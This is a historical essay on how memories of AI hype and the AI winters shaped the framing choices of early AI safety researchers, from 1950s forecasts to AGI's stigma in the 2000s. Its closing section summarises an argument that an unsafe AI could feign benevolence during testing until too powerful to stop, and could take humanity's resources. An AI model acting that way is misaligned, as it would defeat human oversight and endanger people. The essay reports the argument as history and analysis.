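# How fear of hype shaped which AI risks early safety researchers chose to emphasize

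## The question, and what counts as evidence for it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Two of its best-known works from the 2010s seem to have little in common. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, described machines that surpass human intelligence and take over the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase of water because its designer rewarded it only for moving a box across the room, and the vase was in its way.

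The robot came to represent the field to the public. Anthropic, an AI company, later published a conversation among its co-founders in which one of them remembered the 2016 paper as the first mainstream paper on AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's technical agenda to the 2016 paper's five problems, one of which the vase illustrates.

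Amodei and colleagues wrote about the robot rather than a takeover because, they said, extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". That may be the whole explanation. But AI research had already gone through booms of grand promises that ended in lost money and reputation, and anyone who talked about world-conquering machines risked sounding as if they were starting another. The question is how far that risk shaped what safety researchers said between about 2000 and 2021, and whether their caution harmed research or public understanding.

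### Terms

An *AI winter* is a period when disappointment with AI reduces the field's funding and standing. AI researchers coined the phrase. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it to a 1984 panel whose moderator, Drew McDermott, hoped to prevent an AI winter "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

*Hype* means claims about a technology that run ahead of the evidence. People mostly use the word for promised benefits, and *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), on hype among AI researchers, is about overestimated capabilities. Here the word also covers warnings. A prediction that machines will soon overpower humanity assumes they will be enormously capable, which a sceptic can see as the same kind of overstatement found in sales claims.

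*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. Forecasters often prefer the term *human-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a near-synonym whose definition varies by study. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger's 2020 report on research that might lower the risk of human extinction, quotes a 2016 survey in which HLMI stood for "high-level machine intelligence". The survey defined this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher standard than matching a person at most tasks.

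*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It might arise through an *intelligence explosion*, a hypothesized process in which AI able to design better AI would improve very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1959, and Muehlhauser reports that in 1962 Good guessed it would happen in 1978. *Timelines* are estimates of when AGI or something like it will exist.

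People in the field also separate *near-term risks*, the harms from present systems, from *long-term risks*, the harms they expect from much more capable future ones. The two overlap. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a podcast interview for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recalled watching White House symposia at which researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described their own work in terms of control and transparency, which matter for both. Amodei and colleagues define *accident* as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design of an AI system. The term covers both kinds of risk, from a broken vase to most of what Bostrom feared. Amodei said on the podcast that the paper's problems, in a system more powerful than humans, would lead to some of Bostrom's scenarios. This makes the paper awkward evidence, since a reader can take it as a retreat from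 Bostrom's subject or as the same subject in smaller examples.

### Who the early safety researchers were

The early safety researchers were few, and at first most of them were outside AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Katja Grace, who went to stay with this circle in 2009, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that about twenty people lived locally, in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. At Oxford, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute brought the same worries into a university, though among philosophers. The subject was then usually called "machine ethics" or "Friendly AI", and according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), outsiders took it for science fiction or pseudoscience. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) attributes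 the field's start outside academia to the scepticism of mainstream AI researchers.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the main AI textbook, was harder to dismiss. David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, says in the memoir *Diary of a Doomer* that Russell began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. But Krueger also remembers colleagues in deep learning (the study of many-layered neural networks) still dismissing Russell as a man of "good old fashioned AI".

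From about 2015, machine-learning researchers began working on AI safety in larger numbers, among them Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were both at Google when they began the 2016 paper. Yudkowsky had little standing in the AI profession to protect, whereas a doctoral student or a Google employee had to keep working among the sceptics. If fear of hype affected anyone's choice of words, it is more likely to have affected people inside the profession.

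### Three credibility strategies

A *credibility strategy* is a choice of words, topics or examples made partly so that a sceptical audience will listen. The definition includes "partly" because a person can believe every word and still have chosen the words with that audience in mind. Three such choices recur in the period.

*Timeline agnosticism* means arguing for safety work without committing to a date for AGI. Critch and Krueger, for example, write that the timeline is unknown, that the AI winter some expected in the 2010s does not seem to have come, that another still might, and that experts disagree widely, so some research ought to start now. Not everyone sought credibility this way. One of Anthropic's co-founders recalled that the safety team at OpenAI, where several of the co-founders had worked before, studied how AI improves with scale partly because forecasting trends would help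 get safety taken seriously.

Avoiding talk of general intelligence is a separate habit, and it doesn't necessarily soften a claim about risk. Critch and Krueger put human extinction at the centre of their report and argue that an AI system could cause it without being human-level, general or superintelligent. They coin the word "prepotence" for the property that worries them, and their claim is sharper for not relying on the vocabulary of AGI.

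The third choice is the *engineering framing*, which presents AI risk as a matter of making systems reliable and uses examples from present technology. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the blog post that announced the vase paper, Olah (2016) called earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked for practical ways to engineer safe systems. On Conn's podcast, the risk researcher Seth Baum repeated Russell's line that civil engineers call their work building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down. The framing is still in use. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) proposes treating the subject as a branch of technological safety and argues that this would, among other benefits, bring more people into the discussion.

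### Two routes from hype to caution

Hype could have shaped safety researchers' emphasis directly, if they themselves feared another AI winter. People who warn about powerful AI look foolish when others stop expecting it. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety advocates would have less credibility and less leverage, and that critics would call the episode "just another moral panic". But the post is about forecasts of AGI by 2030, so while it shows that the worry makes sense, it is little evidence of whether anybody at MIRI or Oxford had it in 2010. Closer to the period, Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 of a "cry wolf" effect, in which too many unreasonable alarms would discredit all discussion of existential safety. They also feared losing credibility, but because of false alarms rather than a collapse of AI funding.

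In the indirect route, mainstream AI researchers remembered the AI winters, and safety researchers, who needed to persuade them, had to avoid sounding like hype whatever they privately thought about the chance of another bust. The memory is easy to document. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, wrote in a passage that Gary Marcus quotes in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014) that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because of hype. He said much the same to IEEE Spectrum in an interview excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*.

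There is also testimony that such researchers heard risk warnings as hype. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later described a panel that the main American AI society held in 2008 and 2009 on the long-term future of AI. The warnings had come from outside the field, and the feeling was that they were "too alarmist and perhaps 'over-hyped'". In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *Could machines become so intelligent and powerful they pose a threat* reported that some experts thought speculation about superintelligence was harming AI. It presented the vase paper as Google's attempt at a middle way.

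Neither Selman nor the magazine connects this hostility to the winters, but one of Anthropic's co-founders, who came to AI from physics, does. He thought at the time that AI researchers were "psychologically damaged by the AI winter" and that ambitious ideas felt forbidden. Caring about safety requires believing that AI could become very powerful, so the prohibition covered safety too. This is the clearest statement of the indirect route, but it is a newcomer's impression of other people, recalled years later, and it flatters him as a founder who defied the consensus. A colleague in the same conversation partly agreed but attributed the timidity to academia's general aversion to risk, which would have existed without any winter.

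The audience was also divided. A reader commenting on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016) distinguished Andrew Ng, who thought human-level AI absurdly distant and forecasts beyond five years useless, from LeCun and Bengio, who also thought advanced AI far off but approved of people thinking about the long term. Wording cautious enough for Ng might have been more cautious than it needed to be for Bengio.

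### Other explanations for the same behaviour

People may decline to name a date because they don't know it. In the 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger cite, the averaged forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, but Asian respondents expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Past hype can also contribute to this doubt. Muehlhauser had encountered the argument that past AI forecasts were too optimistic, so present ones probably are too. Someone who reasons this way treats the old booms as evidence about forecasting rather than as a threat to reputation, but an outsider can't distinguish their silence about dates from silence meant to protect a reputation.

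A preference for problems that researchers can test would explain the cleaning robot even if reputation played no part. Amodei said on Conn's podcast that his difference with people like Bostrom was "more tactical" and that he highly valued the "empirical feedback loop" of guessing at a fault in a system, testing for it and revising the guess. I see no reason to doubt him, and the preference is ordinary for an experimental scientist.

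Secrecy is another possible explanation. Some safety researchers worry about knowledge too dangerous to spread, which Critch and Krueger, following Bostrom, call information hazards. A person who thought that a detailed account of general intelligence might help somebody build it would keep quiet about the details, and perhaps about dates, but this doesn't explain the choice of a vase as an example.

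Another motive was dislike of sensational press. Amodei was pleased that reporters had treated the 2016 paper as the work of serious engineers and not as a story about Terminator robots. This motive overlaps with fear of hype, since lurid coverage is hype about danger, but it doesn't depend on any memory of AI winters. Climate science has no comparable history of boom and bust, yet Critch and Krueger cite work suggesting that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist.

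### Ranking the evidence

The strongest evidence is a person naming hype or the AI winters as the reason for their own choice of words, but less direct statements are more common. In the Anthropic conversation, a speaker who is evidently Olah calls the 2016 paper "almost a kind of political project". He says that many people did not take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems that others would agree were reasonable and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. He recalls talking to some twenty researchers at Google Brain to build support. His account establishes that the paper was in part a credibility strategy, but not whether the scepticism he faced came from the winters.

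Stated reasons can count against the hypothesis too. Critch and Krueger offer four possible causes for the shortage of technical writing on existential risk from AI:

- the problem involves too many stakeholders for a single researcher to pursue easily;
- computer science has no culture of writing about the harm its products might do;
- most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, which make more concrete examples;
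- science fiction, and press reports that lean on it, put some academics off.

Winters are not among them, although the two authors discuss AI winters a few pages later.

Differences between private and public statements are the next strongest evidence. If someone discusses AGI freely with friends but only cleaning robots in print, the audience probably influenced the choice, though the difference alone can't show which feature of the audience mattered. Jeff Kaufman's notes, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), allow a rough comparison. Amodei discussed AGI by name with Kaufman and said the risk would be much higher if it came soon, through more scaling of existing methods. On the podcast a year earlier, he had stressed how far current systems were from the range of human abilities. His emphasis differed, but he made the same case for testable work in both places, which suggests he meant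 it. Kaufman published the notes, so the conversation was only loosely private.

The weakest evidence is wording that merely suits its audience. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger reproduces an email he sent to his research group after the Future of Life Institute's first big open letter. He complained that the accompanying document on research priorities lacked urgency, and guessed that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He was well placed to judge, and his guess is reasonable, but it is still a guess. In the same email he pointed to darker passages in the document, about systems that would resist being switched off. He also noted that a journalist had admitted to underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence, so some of the mildness that reached the public came from the reporter.

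Engineering language is especially easy to over-read in this way. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, compared safe AI to autopilot software, where engineers choose a design for the guarantees it offers. The conversation then turned immediately to the easiest and fastest route to AGI. He used an engineering comparison even though he had no need to hide the larger subject from his listeners.

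## How AI researchers came to distrust grand claims, 1956 to 2005

The founders of AI research expected quick results. They met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, and Muehlhauser says the peak of AI hype lasted from that meeting until 1973. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders, said the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He added that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He gave no date for this, but predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and a computer would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

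Simon's best-known forecast is milder than it sounds. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but the same passage says people would keep an advantage in some jobs, such as those that involve rough surroundings or serving others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was less ambiguous. In 1961, at 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

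Part of this confidence came from chess. Some early researchers believed that great chess relied on principles common to all intelligent behaviour, so a program that mastered the game would have most of what it needed for everything else. *AI growing up* rejects that inference and adds that researchers can misjudge a problem's difficulty as badly as the public does.

### Good's dates for the intelligence explosion

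I. J. Good's forecasts bear most directly on later warnings about AI. In the 1959 report that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989.

Good explained his reasoning in the same 1962 text in which he named 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's intelligence to cost many times more, and one with the infant Newton's to cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at 10^8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten.

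Good doesn't sound worried in either passage. He expected the machines to take over the problems of science, and in 1959 he added that people would no longer need to work. He gave the warning in 1965, in a passage that Nilsson (2010) quotes in his history of the field. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built before 2000. In 1970 he moved the estimate to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

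By 2005 all of these dates had passed. Good's argument doesn't depend on them, since an intelligence explosion could be just as dangerous in 2050 as in 1978. But anyone who revived the argument also revived a forecast that had failed several times, and a sceptic could easily dismiss the argument along with the forecast.

### How widely researchers shared the optimism

Most early publications on AI did not forecast human-level machines. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the danger of machines taking over was far off, "if we ever have to cross" that bridge. John Pierce of Bell Labs heard Minsky bet on what an IBM computer could eventually do and asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

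A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field gives a better idea of the range of opinion. Of those who estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later. So even near the height of the hype, the largest group expected this after 2022. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

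In 1973 engineers at SRI, a Californian research institute, asked experts when particular products would be developed. They shared the answers with the experts and let them revise their forecasts until the results settled. The median expert expected a prototype of a robot chauffeur in 1992 and of a robot servant able to do all household tasks in 2000. Nilsson, writing in 2009, thought both were still some way off, but he judged the forecasts for other products, such as the voice-operated typewriter, only somewhat too optimistic.

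The most extravagant forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky, one of the most eminent people in the field, expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then undergo an intelligence explosion, educating itself to genius level within months and gaining "incalculable" powers a few months later.

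Minsky denied having said it. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, he wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up". He recalled agreeing instead with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, although Muehlhauser could trace that view of Minsky's back only to 1981. Darrach was certainly careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggesting that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was nearly ready to explore the moon. But Minsky's genuine statements from 1961 and 1967 were bold enough to make the quotation believable even if it was false. Either way, AI researchers felt that the press had wronged them, and they had reason to be wary of reporters as well as of their own promises.

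### Lighthill and the cuts of the 1970s

Governments began to cut funding for parts of AI before 1970. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no useful machine translation of scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and funding for neural network research almost disappeared afterward. Congress then passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund work with a military mission rather than basic research.

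The best-known blow to the field came in Britain in 1973, when the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI for the country's research council. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and robot building, which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw some value in the first two and very little in the third, the part closest to the founders' dream of a general intelligence. In response, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

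By then most researchers had begun to see for themselves how hard the problem was. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The historian Daniel Crevier, quoted by Muehlhauser, says that researchers learned to guard against exaggerating, and that older ones later cautioned younger colleagues against it. Researchers also worried about the field's standing. In 1976 Drew McDermott, then a young AI scientist, wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

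The dream of human-like intelligence also vanished from textbooks once the early predictions had become embarrassing, according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook opened with the aim of making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence. In 1983, Elaine Rich chose a definition of AI that, she wrote, avoided the philosophical issues. Researchers had therefore started to speak more modestly before the second boom, and well before anyone spoke of an AI winter.

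### The expert-systems boom and the 1984 panel

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, usually of the form "if this is true, then conclude that". The first major commercial success was R1, which worked out the components for customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion a year by 1985. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers, the Fifth Generation project, and the United States responded with a research consortium. DARPA started a Strategic Computing programme, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

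This boom differed from the first. Muehlhauser concludes that people in the early 1980s were mostly excited about narrow, saleable products and said little about human-level intelligence. Older researchers still saw a resemblance. Winston told *Fortune* in 1982, "We're being whipsawed by our history." He explained that the field had locked itself into exaggerating more and more when money was scarce, and he feared another round of romantic hopes and great disappointment.

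At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel took up the same fear. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, published the transcript. Drew McDermott, the moderator, set out a worst case for the next five years:

- DARPA's programme collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll";
- the Fifth Generation project leads nowhere and the Japanese government gives up on computing;
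- every start-up fails, and large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest;
- a backlash makes it impossible to get money for anything connected with AI;
- researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

He thought neither this nor a milder version very likely, but he wanted the field to take precautions.

Roger Schank of Yale thought the danger came from big business. Companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected that when those groups disappointed them, company presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials, and research and products would both lose funding. Schank had also overpromised. When a colleague told him ten years earlier that he was claiming too much, he answered that he could do it all in ten years, but he now thought it might take more than fifty.

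The panel mainly wanted researchers to discipline themselves by stating limits. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State said that they should specify what each advance could and could not do, so that users knew which problems it would solve. He recalled that AI people had talked five years earlier of cloning the human mind, which "really scared" him because they were mistaking big theories for strong ones. But the panel didn't agree that the field should aim lower. Schank complained that expectations inside the field had become too low. He said researchers had stopped arguing about the nature of intelligence and were giving slick talks to investors.

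Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had just spent several days discussing AI with members of the public and had found their fears as exaggerated as their hopes. They worried about surveillance, losing their jobs, and becoming helpless in a society run by rigid machines. Waldrop said the fears had some basis and advised the field to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He argued that AI researchers should think about the effects of their work, as physicists had to think about arms control, but soberly and without "crying 'chicken little'". The other panellists did not take up the suggestion and went on to discuss money, training and products. The most famous discussion of AI hype therefore included a call to think publicly about harm, which Waldrop considered compatible with restraint. However, the profession remembered the discussion for what it said about promises.

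One panellist, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, rejected the premise. He considered four kinds of false expectation that customers might hold, such as that every project would succeed or that a finished system would never make mistakes. He thought that in each case disappointed customers would become better informed and carry on. In his experience customers were cautious anyway, and he was often the one with the more grandiose ideas. Ron Ohlander of DARPA also expected government money to continue.

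### The collapse

Drew McDermott's fears proved more accurate than John McDermott's hopes. Expert systems turned out to be *brittle*, meaning they failed as soon as a problem went beyond their rules. Nilsson repeats a story in which John McCarthy entered into a medical system that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test on pregnant women, and the system accepted it. The systems also could not learn, so companies had to pay people to keep the rules up to date. Cheaper general-purpose machines replaced the special computers that ran expert systems.

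Several AI companies closed, and AAAI membership fell until the mid-1990s. DARPA's budget for basic AI and Strategic Computing research fell by about a third between 1987 and 1989, from $47 million to $31 million. This was far less than the total loss of funding in Drew McDermott's worst case. His scenario began with the failure of autonomous vehicles, but Carnegie Mellon's budget for them rose over the same two years.

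The mathematician Jack Schwartz presided over some of these cuts as a DARPA official. He thought AI's history was one of limited successes followed by failure to reach the larger goals they seemed to promise. But he also wrote in 1987 that if people could create artificial intelligence at all, the first successes might lead "swiftly to the construction of artificial superintelligences". He described fears that dictators with robot armies would no longer need human soldiers. He gave no date for superintelligence, so he could take it seriously while doubting what AI researchers were promising.

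### Fewer forecasts, new names and smaller goals

Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive became rare. A collection of published predictions that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate the growth of computing power until it matches an estimate for the brain. The count is probably too low, since Muehlhauser found several forecasts from various periods that the collection had missed. He thinks experts made so few forecasts partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. It is unclear whether they feared embarrassment or didn't know when human-level AI would arrive, and the same is true of later safety researchers.

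Name changes are easier to interpret because some people explained them. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from a large company said that his group was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and was "trying to drop the term 'AI'". He called this expectation management. The boom was still at its height, so he was acting on a fear of disappointment that had not yet happened. Senator says that during AI winters researchers keep the term out of their funding proposals and write "machine intelligence", "decision support" or "optimization" instead. The habit lasted. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who wrote that many machine-learning experts would be surprised or irritated to have their work called AI, which to them meant a "long list of failed ideas".

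The phrase "expert system" disappeared from paper titles at the main AAAI conference, but in 1994, 5 of 16 titles at its sister conference for working applications still used the word "expert". People whose systems worked had less need for a new label. Some new names were also accurate, because specialised AI was merging with statistics and control engineering.

The change in ambition is the hardest to document, and the main witness is Nils Nilsson, who had worked on robots since the 1960s. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom quotes Nilsson's complaint, which Santilli reproduces on a personal website, that concern for respectability had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". Nilsson heard them argue that the field had once been criticised for its "flossiness" and should not risk its new standing. He thought one result was that they concentrated on "weak AI", which aids human thought,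 and moved away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence.

Nilsson's account is direct testimony that a wish for respectability changed what people worked on. But he was describing colleagues, not himself, and he had a stake in the matter. When he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors asked, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?", and his answer seldom satisfied them. He also lost a project to DARPA's cuts in 1987. Researchers who wanted money had to offer something specific, whether or not they cared how ambitious they sounded.

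In 1995, Nilsson gave another explanation for AI's turn to expert programs in the 1970s, writing that it happened partly because building general intelligence was "very hard". His *Routes to the Summit* compares the task to climbing an unconquered peak.

Peers in computer science also pushed AI researchers to do respectable work. In *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, Edsger Dijkstra, one of the most admired computer scientists of the time, called automatic theorem proving "a respectable branch of AI" because a formal proof is solid whatever one thinks of the program that found it. He had little else good to say about AI. A researcher who wanted his approval would have avoided talk of general intelligence even if funding had never fallen.

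Nilsson spent his later career arguing against the retreat. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he predicted that the field would soon return to general, humanlike competence and use specialised programs as tools. Ten years later he published an article whose title was the reaction he expected, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes its main proposal, an "employment test" to replace Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the share of those jobs they could do acceptably. The test gave human-level AI a concrete meaning without requiring anyone to predict when it would arrive.

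The revival he predicted was slow to come. In his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) wrote that little work was being done toward human-level AI and asked why.

### Whether the winters were as bad as people remember

Historians and participants disagree about when the AI winters happened. Senator counts two, one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Nilsson calls the later one the AI winter and says it "endured only for a season". Haigh puts the AI winter in the 1990s and early 2000s, and he titled an earlier column "There Was No 'First AI Winter'".

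Haigh's view of the 1970s has good support. Nilsson describes about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up despite the Lighthill report and the Mansfield Amendment. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he arrived in 1974. At the 1984 panel, someone asked Ohlander about DARPA's speech-understanding project, which had ended in 1975 with a reputation for failure, followed by deep cuts. Ohlander hadn't been there, but colleagues had told him the agency wanted the money for newer things, and he said most of its AI programme had survived.

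All this is evidence against a general collapse in the 1970s, but some researchers did suffer. Speech researchers lost much of their funding, translation and neural-network researchers lost nearly all of theirs, and most British universities lost government support for AI. Steady overall funding would have been little comfort to these researchers, and their students and colleagues saw what happened.

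Fear of hype also rose and fell at different times from funding. Winston's warning in 1982 and the panel in 1984 both came while funding was rising, and both drew on memories of a decade in which, by Nilsson's account, total funding had held up. People were reacting to what they believed had happened, and to the damage they thought another disappointment would do. Incentives also favored caution, because a researcher who promised too much could become a standing joke, as Simon did over chess, while one who promised too little rarely suffered for it.

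Later accounts also exaggerated the founders' predictions. Writers still repeat the three-to-eight-year forecast that Minsky disowned. Even Haigh, who is sceptical of the usual story about the AI winters, writes that Simon in 1960 predicted "general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade". Simon had allowed twenty years, and expected people to keep their advantage in many jobs. Someone who learned the field's history from these accounts would think the founders more reckless than they were, and would take more care not to resemble them.

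By the early 2000s, AI's history of overpromising was a familiar cautionary tale. In *21st-Century AI*, Menzies (2003) told readers of an engineering magazine that AI had many reasons to be proud but that "it wasn't always this way", and compared the boom of the 1980s with the dot-com bubble. When *Skeptic* magazine published Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry* in 2006, its editor recalled in the introduction that computer scientists and futurists had promised human-level AI "soon" for decades. Even in the middle of the deep-learning boom, a blogger who posted *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) remarked that the 1984 transcript described "the feelings of many an AI researcher today".

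## Warnings about general intelligence and the profession's response, 2000 to 2013

### AGI as the polite name

In the 1980s Ben Goertzel wanted to work on machines with general intelligence, but found that computer science departments were mostly working on other things. He took a doctorate in mathematics instead and privately called his subject "real AI". He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that until about 2002 it seemed hopeless to try to interest anyone else in it.

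Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began editing a book about ambitious AI projects under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he knew this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology.) The editors also considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, but it implied that other people's systems, including Deep Blue, were "weak AI", and they thought that was needlessly insulting. Many researchers later found "artificial general intelligence" boastful, but it was the least provocative option the editors considered.

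People who used the term AGI presented it as a return to the field's original ambition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to people frustrated by the field's narrowing in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The first AGI conference's organisers wrote in their call for papers that AI had initially aimed at "thinking machines" (Williams, 2007, *CFP*). They added that researchers had turned to narrow tasks, as steps in that direction, because the original task "proved very difficult".

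Nilsson had been making much the same complaint since 1995. Goertzel nevertheless chose not to build on older discussions of human-level AI, because he thought they tied the goal to particular methods and he wanted a community open to any method.

### What the label cost

Goertzel and Bruce Klein held the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. There Goertzel realised that many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests and ambitions", and in some cases whole research projects, but did not discuss them openly because of the risk to their reputations. He told Muehlhauser that these researchers wanted to talk about AGI "but were ashamed to admit it to their peers".

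This is good evidence that a stigma existed, since Goertzel knew these people and was describing what they hid. But he doesn't say where the stigma came from, and the old cycles of hype are only one possible source. Klein, for example, was a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, and he took up AGI after Goertzel convinced him that it could solve the biology of ageing. A cautious academic might have avoided the AGI community because of such associations even if AI had never had a winter. Goertzel also had a stake in the story, since he says one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects.

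Legg also recalled how people reacted to his predictions of when AGI would arrive. In 2010 he founded the company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, with the aim of building AGI. He told TIME in 2023 that he used to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". So he used the stigma to select staff. He also made his forecast public, giving even odds in a 2011 interview that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading deep learning researchers, "thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction", he said. They may have been objecting only to the forecast, and not to the term AGI.

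The evidence about Hassabis is weaker. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes a talk in San Francisco in August 2010 at which Hassabis announced that he would discuss different approaches to building something, then stalled before saying "AGI". Hodson thought he looked as though he had just realised he was stating his ambition out loud. But Hodson also describes him trying to control his nerves, which may be why he stalled.

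The stigma weakened fairly early. AGI conferences took place every year from 2008. Goertzel and several co-authors, some from large firms such as IBM, published an article on AGI in *AI Magazine*, the field's mainstream periodical. AAAI also let the conference organisers advertise to its members. By 2013 a researcher could attend an AGI conference without much secrecy, although the term "AGI" did not become common at leading companies until later.

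Most of these people wanted to build AGI and expected it to do good. Anyone who wanted to warn about it had to persuade colleagues that it was possible before they could argue that it was dangerous.

### The Singularity Institute's argument

The Singularity Institute's founders set out in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but within a few years the institute was warning about the dangers. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) summarized the institute's argument in a few pages for newcomers.

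They started from Good's idea that machines able to improve themselves would soon leave human intelligence far behind. They warned that an AI could endanger people without hating them, by using the scarce resources people need for survival to pursue some other goal. If it had access to data networks and robots, it might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. Testing might not reveal the problem, because an unsafe AI would have a reason to imitate a benevolent one until it was too powerful to destroy.

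They also argued that the change might be too fast for people to respond. Every improvement makes an AI better at AI research, but the easiest improvements come first, so progress could slow down. They expected the first effect to outweigh the second, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. If hardware kept improving while programmers struggled with the software, there might be a glut of computers by the time somebody solved the problem, and the new AI could run on them as many fast copies. They added that humans are probably not close to any upper limit on intelligence, since we are merely the first, and "possibly dumbest", species capable of producing a technological civilisation.

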